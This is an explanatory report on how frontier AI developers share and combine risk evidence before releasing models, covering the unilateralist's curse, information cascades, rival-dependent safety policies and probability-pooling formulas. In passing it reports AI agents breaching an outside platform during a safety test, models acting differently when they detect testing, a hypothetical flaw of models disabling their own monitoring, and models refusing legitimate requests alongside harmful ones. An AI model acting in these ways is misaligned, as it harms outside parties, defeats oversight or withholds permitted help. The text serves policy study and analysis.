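# How AI developers pool safety judgements before releasing a model

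## What is decided before a release, and who holds the evidence

A release decision is the choice to make an AI model available inside the company that built it, to selected customers, to the public through a service, or as a file that anyone can download. Frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable, make this choice several times a year. Each time, someone has to state how likely they think the model is to cause serious harm. This risk judgement may be a probability, a grade, or a yes or no.

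Many different people and organisations hold the evidence for that judgement. The staff who trained a model know things about it that their executives don't. A rival may have seen the same fault in its own model, and a government may have classified knowledge about weapons that company testers aren't allowed to read. Private evidence means test results, incidents or internal knowledge that one party has and the others lack. Pooling means combining several parties' evidence or risk judgements into one judgement.

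Developers usually set some of the terms for a release in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon, at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who gets access. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose.

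According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a developer asks whether a model is safe to deploy at all and which guardrails would make the deployment safe. A worrying test result can therefore lead the developer to change its deployment plan or to decide against release. The paper, whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also offers a rule of thumb for the worst risks. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Under this rule, a developer can't justify release by arguing that nobody is likely to misuse the model.

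### Four forms of release

A developer's own engineers start working with a model before it is released. The developer can switch the model off at any moment, but that doesn't undo what it has already done. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The breach happened during a safety test, so it harmed an outside company without any customer using the agents.

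With limited access, the developer admits selected customers or testers and can close their accounts if something goes wrong. A public service is open to anyone who signs up, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer still keeps the model on its own computers, so it can add a filter, replace a version or withdraw the service, though withdrawal is harder once customers have built on the model. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises to customers and investors about launch dates, so that they could still back out of a release.

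None of this works for downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a corrected version. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards, or train the model further until it has dangerous abilities it lacked at release. Safety results from tests on a closed model therefore do not carry over to the same model in downloadable form. In 2023, no method reliably prevented people from removing safeguards. Better methods could weaken the argument about safeguards, but developers would still be unable to recall copies.

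Shevlane and colleagues described safe deployment as a gradual process in which the developer widens the model's exposure as evidence about its safety builds up from tests and from early, small-scale use, so each stage provides evidence for the next. If a developer wrongly judges a public service to be safe, the damage continues until someone notices and acts, but the developer can't end the damage this way once it has released a model's weights. The case for gathering everyone's evidence beforehand is therefore strongest when the developer plans to release weights.

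### The evidence, and who sees it

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, such as whether it can find a weakness in software and write code to exploit it. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing, including deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. Another ability on the list, "situational awareness", undermines tests for the others because a model that has it can tell whether it is in a test or in real use, and can behave differently in each.

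Tests of safeguards check whether the protections hold under attack, but simple tests can mislead. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes research Anthropic published in November 2026 on how a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore simulates whole conversations and fails the model if any answer is inappropriate. A high refusal rate on single questions is weaker evidence, and a model can also achieve one by refusing legitimate questions along with harmful ones.

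Records of behaviour during training and internal use cover what the model did outside formal tests. They include logs of flagged actions and notes on when engineers stepped in to change the training. Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or escaped its limits. Their number can be in dispute. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, in a suit against OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a count that no court has tested.

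The last kind of evidence is how hard the testers tried, which is easy to overlook. A model may score low on a capability test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers had little time and poor tools. It may score well on a safety test because it is safe, or because the test questions had leaked into its training data, a problem that Kumari also reported from Anthropic's research. Shevlane and colleagues warned developers against fixes that change a model's test scores without correcting the underlying fault. The people who ran the training may know whether this has happened, but a reader cannot tell from the final score.

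The usual pattern of access looks roughly like this, though a contract or an emergency can change any cell.

| Evidence | Testing team | Executives | Outside assessors | Governments | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Full results | Summaries and grades | Their own tests, and the developer's results if the contract allows | Their own tests, if the developer gives access | Published scores |
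| Tests of safeguards | Full results | Summaries and grades | Their own tests, and the developer's results if the contract allows | Their own tests, if the developer gives access | Published accounts, and their own probing of models on sale |
| Training and internal-use records | Much of it, with help from the training staff | Cases that staff bring to them | Selected records, under contract | What the developer volunteers | Almost nothing |
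| Incidents | Those that the company has detected | Serious cases | Cases within their assignment | Cases that the developer reports | Public disclosures |
| How hard testers tried | First-hand | Only if they ask | What they learn from staff | Little | Almost nothing |

Shevlane and colleagues concluded that nothing can replace internal testing, because a developer's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than an API gives. They also suggested that the safety testers be independent of the teams that build the models and report directly to the company's leaders. Raw findings would then pass through fewer people before reaching the person who decides.

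An outside assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. What the assessor can see depends on its contract. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reported that, depending on the evaluation, their staff may see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but found that they fell short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

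Governments mostly depend on what developers offer. In the United States, a presidential order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced in November would require developers to give the National Security Agency the model along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to take the government's place.

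### Evidence, conclusions and decisions

Parties can share evidence, such as test transcripts or a log of what went wrong, or a conclusion, such as "this model is below our threshold". They can also share the decision itself, so that a release needs the consent of more than one party.

Suppose that developers A and B use the same training method, and both wonder whether it produces models that learn to switch off their own monitoring. Each initially puts the chance of this flaw at 1 per cent and would halt a release at 10 per cent. A finds an odd gap in its logs of internal use, and B finds an unexplained failure in a safeguard test. Each finding is six times as probable if the flaw exists than if it does not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 6. Using only its own finding, each developer raises its odds from 1:99 to 6:99, a probability of about 5.7 per cent. Each tells the other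 that its result is under the limit, and both release with more confidence than before.

If they had exchanged the findings instead, the odds would have been 6 × 6 = 36 to 99, a probability of about 27 per cent and far over the limit. This assumes that, once one knows whether the flaw exists, neither finding makes the other more likely. Exchanging the two figures of 5.7 per cent would have been better than exchanging verdicts, but only for someone who knew that both developers had started from 1 per cent and that neither had used the other's finding. Simply averaging the figures would still give 5.7 per cent.

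A joint vote on their separate verdicts would not have helped A and B, because both verdicts favoured release. Sharing evidence does not guarantee a joint decision either. A and B could agree on 27 per cent and still choose separately, in which case the one with the laxer limit goes ahead. This is the setting of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic party tends to decide when any one of several can act alone.

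There can be good reasons to share only a conclusion. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their experts had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods while testing unreleased models. According to the Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* (iDNES.cz), the companies had informed the US government immediately and were consulting it in detail on what to publish. They assured the public that the findings posed no immediate threat but did not release the methods behind the findings, which might have helped attackers. Outsiders therefore had to take the assurance on trust.

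Conclusions are also hard to share between developers unless everyone grades on the same scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explained the scoring, which so far covers cyberattacks. Raters give zero to three points for each of four properties: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Because added ability is measured against the tools available at the time, a zero from 2026 will not mean the same as a zero from 2028. Anyone who pools these grades also needs their dates and baselines.

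### Where pooling happens

Developers pool safety judgements in three places. The first is within a single company, where testers, engineers and executives must settle on one position. Most of the evidence starts there, and Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies developing the models.

Pooling between companies is less developed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety cooperation for several weeks by mid-September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report. The talks did not appear to concern an agreement to slow or stop development. OpenAI and Anthropic had also discussed a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that the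 proposed terms gave each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Such tests could expose a fault in a model already on sale, and perhaps help its developer find a similar one in its successor, but they would come too late to inform the tested model's own release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still in progress, whereas the headline of The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, used the past tense.

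The third place is an outside body that looks at several companies. This can be an assessor, such as METR, which reported on four developers, or a government office. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for the end of 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers remained unspecified. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that its planners had not settled whether it would test models itself. By 4 December 2026 there was no reliable report of its launch.

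As of early December 2026, rival frontier developers have no known standing procedure for jointly approving each other's releases. The nearest thing to outside approval comes from the US government, and its status is unclear. The June order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, yet *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in all but name. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise states that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders cannot check either description against the rules because the White House did not publish the testing framework it completed in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

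## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone

The unilateralist's curse matters most when a single release affects everybody, because the other developers' caution then protects no one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such actions happen too often even if every party is unbiased and cares only about the common good. The party with the most optimistic estimate is the one that acts, and that estimate is usually too high.

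Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine thought this secrecy shut the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to have a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

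### The model

Each of N parties can carry out an initiative, and each wants to do so only if its true value, V*, is positive. Nobody knows V*. Each party has an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, a party wrongly favours the initiative if its error is larger than −V*, so the probability of that mistake is

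p = 1 − F(−V*)

Nothing happens only if all N parties avoid the mistake. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that V* is −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. F(1) is 0.841, so a single party mistakenly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With two parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29 per cent. That chance rises to about 50 per cent with four parties, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. Each party is as careful as before, and the estimates still average −1. But the highest of five estimates is typically about +0.16, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead.

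According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, larger groups usually judge better if their members are right more often than not and make independent errors. That result applies to the group's average or majority judgement, but the highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows.

The problem is milder when someone can undo the action. Even then, the parties may waste effort reversing each other's decisions, and the damage may happen before anyone notices.

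### Judging as if everyone else had declined

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. They consider what they would think the item was worth if they learned that everyone else had valued it lower.

A developer considering a release can reason in the same way. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, because otherwise another developer will release the model anyway. It should therefore judge the release as if its own estimate were the most favourable.

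Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when V* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors have the same variance. A lone party does best by acting whenever its estimate is above 0. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

One can check the figure for two parties by hand. The noise in each party's estimate varies as much as V* does, so a party whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value halfway between 0.54 and zero, which is 0.27. When it also supposes that the other party's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls by another 0.27, to zero. The party is therefore indifferent at 0.54 and should hold back with any lower estimate.

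With four parties and V* = −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. It also stops some good releases. If V* = +1, the chance that nobody releases the model rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

To set the threshold, a party has to know how many others could act, how noisy their estimates are and whether they use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually do this, especially because real benefits and harms can rarely be reduced to one number. A developer can still apply the idea roughly by asking why its rivals haven't released something similar when they could have.

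### Talking first, or deferring

Under the paper's principle of conformity, a party acting for the common good should lower its chance of acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. One way to do this is to raise its own threshold for acting. The paper also considers sharing evidence before anyone decides and leaving the decision to the group.

Sharing data and reasoning can resolve the disagreement. But the parties may not know who the others are, and communication takes time. If the question is whether to publish a dangerous method, sharing the evidence may reveal the method. People also still disagree after full briefings. Robert Aumann proved that rational parties with the same starting beliefs must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge, but real parties rarely start with the same beliefs.

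Deference works even if the parties never agree. Each party keeps its own opinion but follows a shared rule when it acts, which Bostrom and colleagues summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest party decide, would remove the bias towards action. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote. A party that cannot communicate with the others can imagine how they would vote and follow the imagined result.

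In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which led to broad agreement on guidelines.

With five parties and the same errors as before, the rules compare as follows.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good initiative (V* = +1) is stopped |
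|---|---|---|
| Any one party can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named party | 16% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% |
| Any one party can block | 0.01% | 58% |

The bottom row shows the curse in reverse. When any party can block an initiative, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, and good initiatives fail too often. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have this power over its resolutions. If every frontier developer had to consent to every release, the industry would replace a bias towards releasing models with a bias against it. That might be worthwhile for a release that nobody can undo, but it would be harder to justify for an ordinary product update.

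Someone also has to decide who can vote. If only those able to carry out the initiative can vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among frontier developers, for example, would exclude companies that stayed out of frontier AI because they thought it too dangerous. It might also include a developer that intends to release its model whatever the result. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the country most favourable to the initiative can still allow it.

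### Objections

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. Society often has ways to catch optimists' mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of development exist to detect the dangers. Markets depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. A staged release of an AI model provides a check similar to the later stages of drug development, but publishing the weights does not.

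The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. People already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, and the essay argues that in most fields the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms. It accepts that weapons technology needs special caution but describes altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of that danger.

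Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), who proposed the principle, had conceded much of this in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They admitted that it could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They suggested that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. The curse may also have partly corrected for excessive pressure to conform in the past. If that pressure persists, removing only the curse could make matters worse.

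Readers who replied to the essay questioned whether history is a good guide when new technologies can have irreversible global effects. One pointed out that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church did not have. Another advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because a group learns little from combining opinions that its members have copied from one another.

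The essay's case is weaker for AI releases than for science or rescue, because it relies on strong pressure against acting alone, whereas competition pushes AI developers towards release. The case is stronger for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the colleagues who could have done the same would presumably have voted against it. An employee who wants to reveal a danger inside an AI company may be in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues suggested counting outsiders' votes in such cases, and a vote that included outsiders might have approved Ellsberg's leak.

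The 2013 paper also considered the danger of helping powerful groups coordinate. Society may be better off if the bosses of a criminal cartel find it hard to stay together. Large AI companies that agreed among themselves which models could be released might likewise serve their own interests at everyone else's expense.

### How well the model fits AI releases

In the theoretical model, there is one initiative, and its value, V*, is the same whoever carries it out. But frontier developers release different AI models. If five of them each launch a chatbot service, there is no single V*, because each launch adds its own benefits and risks, and a fault in one AI model may be absent from the others.

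The fit is much closer when one release exposes everyone. Once a developer has published the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, its rivals can no longer protect anyone from that ability by keeping similar models closed. The same is true of a dangerous method, such as a way to strip out safeguards or an attack on widely used encryption. If several companies know the method, any one of them can make it public.

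The parties in the model want only what is good for everyone, but developers also have commercial motives. If the prospect of revenue raised all five estimates by half a standard deviation, the chance of a wrongful release would rise from 58 to 84 per cent. Sharing evidence can correct an honest overestimate, but it gives a developer no reason to hold back a release it expects to be profitable and harmful to others. Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation can make developers less willing to release.

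Developers' errors are also correlated, because they use similar tests and training methods and can all miss the same fault. If the errors of any two parties had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead with a harmful initiative would be about 41 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if the errors were independent. But pooling would also help less, because the chance that the average of the five estimates wrongly favours the initiative would rise from 1 to about 10 per cent.

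### Earlier releases as evidence

In the theoretical model, the parties decide without seeing what the others do, but real developers see what their rivals release. A developer with doubts may be reassured that others went ahead. Economists call it an information cascade when people follow earlier decisions despite their own evidence.

Suppose several developers decide in turn whether to release a model built with the same new training method. Before any tests, the method is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each developer runs one test, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent. Each releases its model if it thinks the method is more likely to be safe than dangerous, and follows its own test if it thinks the two are equally likely. Later developers see who released but not the test results.

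Developer A's test suggests that the method is safe, so A releases. B's test also suggests safety, and B releases too. If B had seen a warning sign, that would have cancelled out A's result, and B would have followed its own test and held back. Everyone can therefore infer that both A and B had favourable results.

C's test gives a warning sign. Each favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of safety, so the two earlier releases together give odds of 49 to 9. C's own result multiplies these by 3/7, leaving odds of 7 to 3, so C is still 70 per cent confident of safety and releases despite its own evidence. C would have released whatever its test found, so D learns nothing from C's release and is in the same position as C was.

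If D and E also see warning signs, the five results together make it 70 per cent likely that the method is dangerous, yet all five developers release. None has reasoned badly, since each used all the information it had, but the three that saw warning signs did not share their results. If all five had exchanged their test results, this would not have happened.

Actual developers should require far more than even odds of safety, and a stricter limit would change these numbers. They should also allow for other reasons a rival may have released. If commercial pressure would have made A and B release half the time despite a warning, C should be only 42 per cent confident of safety after seeing their two releases and its own warning, and should hold back. Months of public use without serious incidents are better evidence, because they show how the released model itself behaves.

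### Policies that depend on rivals

A rival's release can also influence a developer that doesn't take it as a sign of safety. The developer may argue that if a danger already exists, its own release adds little to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause like this, headed "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer releases a model above one of the framework's two capability thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust (in this context, lower) its own requirements in that area.

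To invoke the clause, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid what it calls a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's and provide evidence that it has done so. OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its internal Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' deployments when assessing whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

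This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

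Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out the clause when the framework appeared. Even with its promise to remain more protective than a rival, OpenAI could lower its safeguards most of the way to that rival's level. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least cautious one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. The unilateralist's curse would then affect the standards of the whole industry as well as single releases.

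OpenAI's reasoning is strongest for abilities that a rival has already made available to everyone. If anyone can download a model that gives real help with a weapon, a second model with weaker filters may add little danger. The argument doesn't work for accidents caused by a developer's own model, because an escape by a rival's agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to escape. OpenAI would also have trouble confirming what safeguards a rival had, because developers see little of each other's tests.

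Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not keep to similar commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

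According to PC Gamer, Anthropic had come to see the old promise as largely pointless while everyone else pressed ahead. The model gives this argument some support, because if one of the five parties withdraws, the chance that somebody carries out the harmful initiative falls only from 58 to 50 per cent. But a developer that pauses also removes the danger from its own training runs and internal use, whatever its rivals do. And a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

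Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 of its policy, in April, that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems" even where the policy did not require this. The policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. Rivals and the public can learn little from this clarification about when Anthropic would pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down without an agreement that their rivals would do the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

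Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20 per cent extra computing, which a less careful rival could use to build better models. OpenAI complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. It therefore proposed common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set capability limit.

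OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

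## Combining risk estimates when the evidence overlaps

The five parties in the previous section did well when they acted on the average of their estimates, because their errors were independent and mostly cancelled out. A developer's reported probability is harder to average, because it mixes a starting belief with whatever evidence the developer has seen. Two developers who report the same figure may have read the same test result or run two different tests. The right way to combine their reports depends on which happened, and nobody can tell from the figures alone.

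### Three reports of 30 per cent

Suppose three developers want to know whether a class of models, such as those built with a new training method, is dangerous. Each starts from a probability of 10 per cent (the prior), studies its evidence and then reports 30 per cent.

As odds, 10 per cent is 1 to 9 and 30 per cent is 3 to 7. The evidence behind each report must therefore have multiplied the odds by

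(3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 27/7 ≈ 3.86

The likelihood ratio of the evidence is 3.86. Combining the reports means multiplying the prior odds by 3.86 once for each separate piece of evidence.

| What the three reports rest on | Combined odds | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| All three saw the same evidence | 1/9 × 3.86 = 0.43 | 30% |
| Two saw the same evidence, one saw independent evidence | 1/9 × 3.86² = 1.65 | 62% |
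| All three saw independent evidence | 1/9 × 3.86³ = 6.38 | 86% |

"Independent" means the same here as in the earlier example of developers A and B. A company that halts releases at 50 per cent should go ahead in the first case and stop in the other two, even though it receives the same three reports each time. Anyone pooling the reports therefore has to find out what evidence each one is based on.

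Partial overlap is probably the usual case. Suppose all three developers have read about the same incident, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each has run a private test with a ratio of 1.93. Each still reports 30 per cent, because 2 × 1.93 is 3.86. The incident should count once and the tests three times, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 2 × 1.93³, or about 1.6, a probability of 61 per cent. Treating the reports as independent would count the incident three times and give 86 per cent.

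### Three pooling formulas

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The logarithmic pool, for a yes-or-no question, is a weighted average of the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Bayesian combination multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each separate piece of evidence:

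p/(1 − p) = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

An average can't go above the highest report or below the lowest, so when all three developers report 30 per cent, both averages come to 30 per cent whatever the weights. Averaging the three reports is therefore correct only if they rest on the same evidence.

The two averages differ when the developers' reports differ. If the third developer reports 1 per cent instead of 30, equal weights give 20 per cent with the linear pool and 11 per cent with the logarithmic pool. Bayesian combination gives 13 per cent if the evidence is independent. Reports close to 0 or 1 have more influence in a logarithmic pool, and a single report of exactly zero makes the result zero, which is a serious drawback when one overconfident developer could cancel the others' warnings.

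An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether developers update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose that the developers who reported 30, 30 and 1 per cent all learn of an incident with a likelihood ratio of 4. The logarithmic pool gives 33 per cent in either order. The linear pool gives 43 per cent if they update first and 51 per cent if they pool first. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that a logarithmic pool has this consistency, called external Bayesianity, if its weights add up to 1.

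One advantage of the linear pool is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave for that event, so a panel can pool its views on cyberattacks without asking about anything else. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a review of pooling rules, only linear pools, in a slightly generalised form, have this property.

Neither property helps with overlapping evidence. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), which traces linear pooling to work by Stone in 1961, says its axioms for linear pooling apply when either the person doing the pooling cannot see anyone's private information or everyone already shares it. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011), a physics paper that also reviews the ordinary pooling rules, recommends multiplying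 in the opposite case, when people began with the same prior and differ only because they collected different data.

In another approach, one person, whom statisticians call a supra-Bayesian, uses everybody's reports as evidence to update their own belief. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) notes that this person may be real or fictitious, and inside or outside the group. A supra-Bayesian can handle any pattern of overlap but has to know or guess the pattern first.

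### Agreement between rational people

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) seems to offer a way around the problem. It proves that two rational people with the same prior must agree on the probability of an event, even if they have seen different evidence, if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. This means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

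To prove this, let S stand for everything that is common knowledge between A and B. A could hold any of several pieces of evidence compatible with S. A's probability for the event must be q whichever one A holds, or B could not be sure of it. The probability of the event given S alone is an average of these identical probabilities, so it is also q. The same argument for B shows that it is r, so q and r must be equal.

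The theorem implies that the three developers wouldn't stay at 30 per cent if each had run its own test. Each would infer from the other reports that the other tests had also given warnings, and would move to 86 per cent. But they can infer this only if they know that the tests were separate. Aumann's model assumes that everyone knows what evidence the others might have received, and real developers usually don't know this. They may also start from different priors and have reasons to distort their reports.

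Even ideal reasoners can agree on a probability that doesn't reflect all their evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to A and the other to B, and asks both how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50 per cent, and neither learns anything from the other's answer. If they had told each other which side they saw, both would have known whether the coins matched. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that people who keep announcing their revised probabilities will eventually agree, but not necessarily on the figure their combined evidence supports.

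### Correcting an average for what people share

Forecasting researchers often have a list of probabilities but know little about the evidence or reasoning behind them. They have found that the average tends to be too cautious, and that extremizing, which means moving the average towards 0 or 1, can improve it. One way to do this is to multiply the average's log-odds by a number greater than 1.

Ville Satopää and colleagues offered an explanation in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). In their model, which *Partial Information Framework* (2015) develops further, all forecasters share some basic information, and each also sees part of the remaining evidence. Each forecast is correct given what that forecaster has seen. The average of these forecasts is not extreme enough because no single forecaster has all the evidence, and the less their evidence overlaps,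 the more extremizing the average needs. The average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often needed little or no extremizing. The 2014 paper attributes this to their forecasts having already converged close to what someone with all the evidence would say.

The usual formula can go badly wrong for rare dangers. If one doubles the log-odds of the three developers' average, 30 per cent falls to 16 per cent, although two independent pieces of evidence should have raised it to 62. The formula moves the average away from 50 per cent, but the evidence had moved each developer away from 10 per cent. One should extremize away from the prior instead:

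odds = 1/9 × 3.86ᵃ

Setting *a* to 1, 2 or 3 gives 30, 62 or 86 per cent, as in the table. Choosing *a* means estimating how many separate pieces of evidence there are. Forecasting researchers can fit *a* to thousands of past questions with known answers, but AI developers have no such record of disasters.

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll learn about the overlap without seeing the evidence by asking each person for a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Someone who relies on shared evidence expects the others to agree, while someone who relies on private evidence expects the others' estimates to be closer to the prior.

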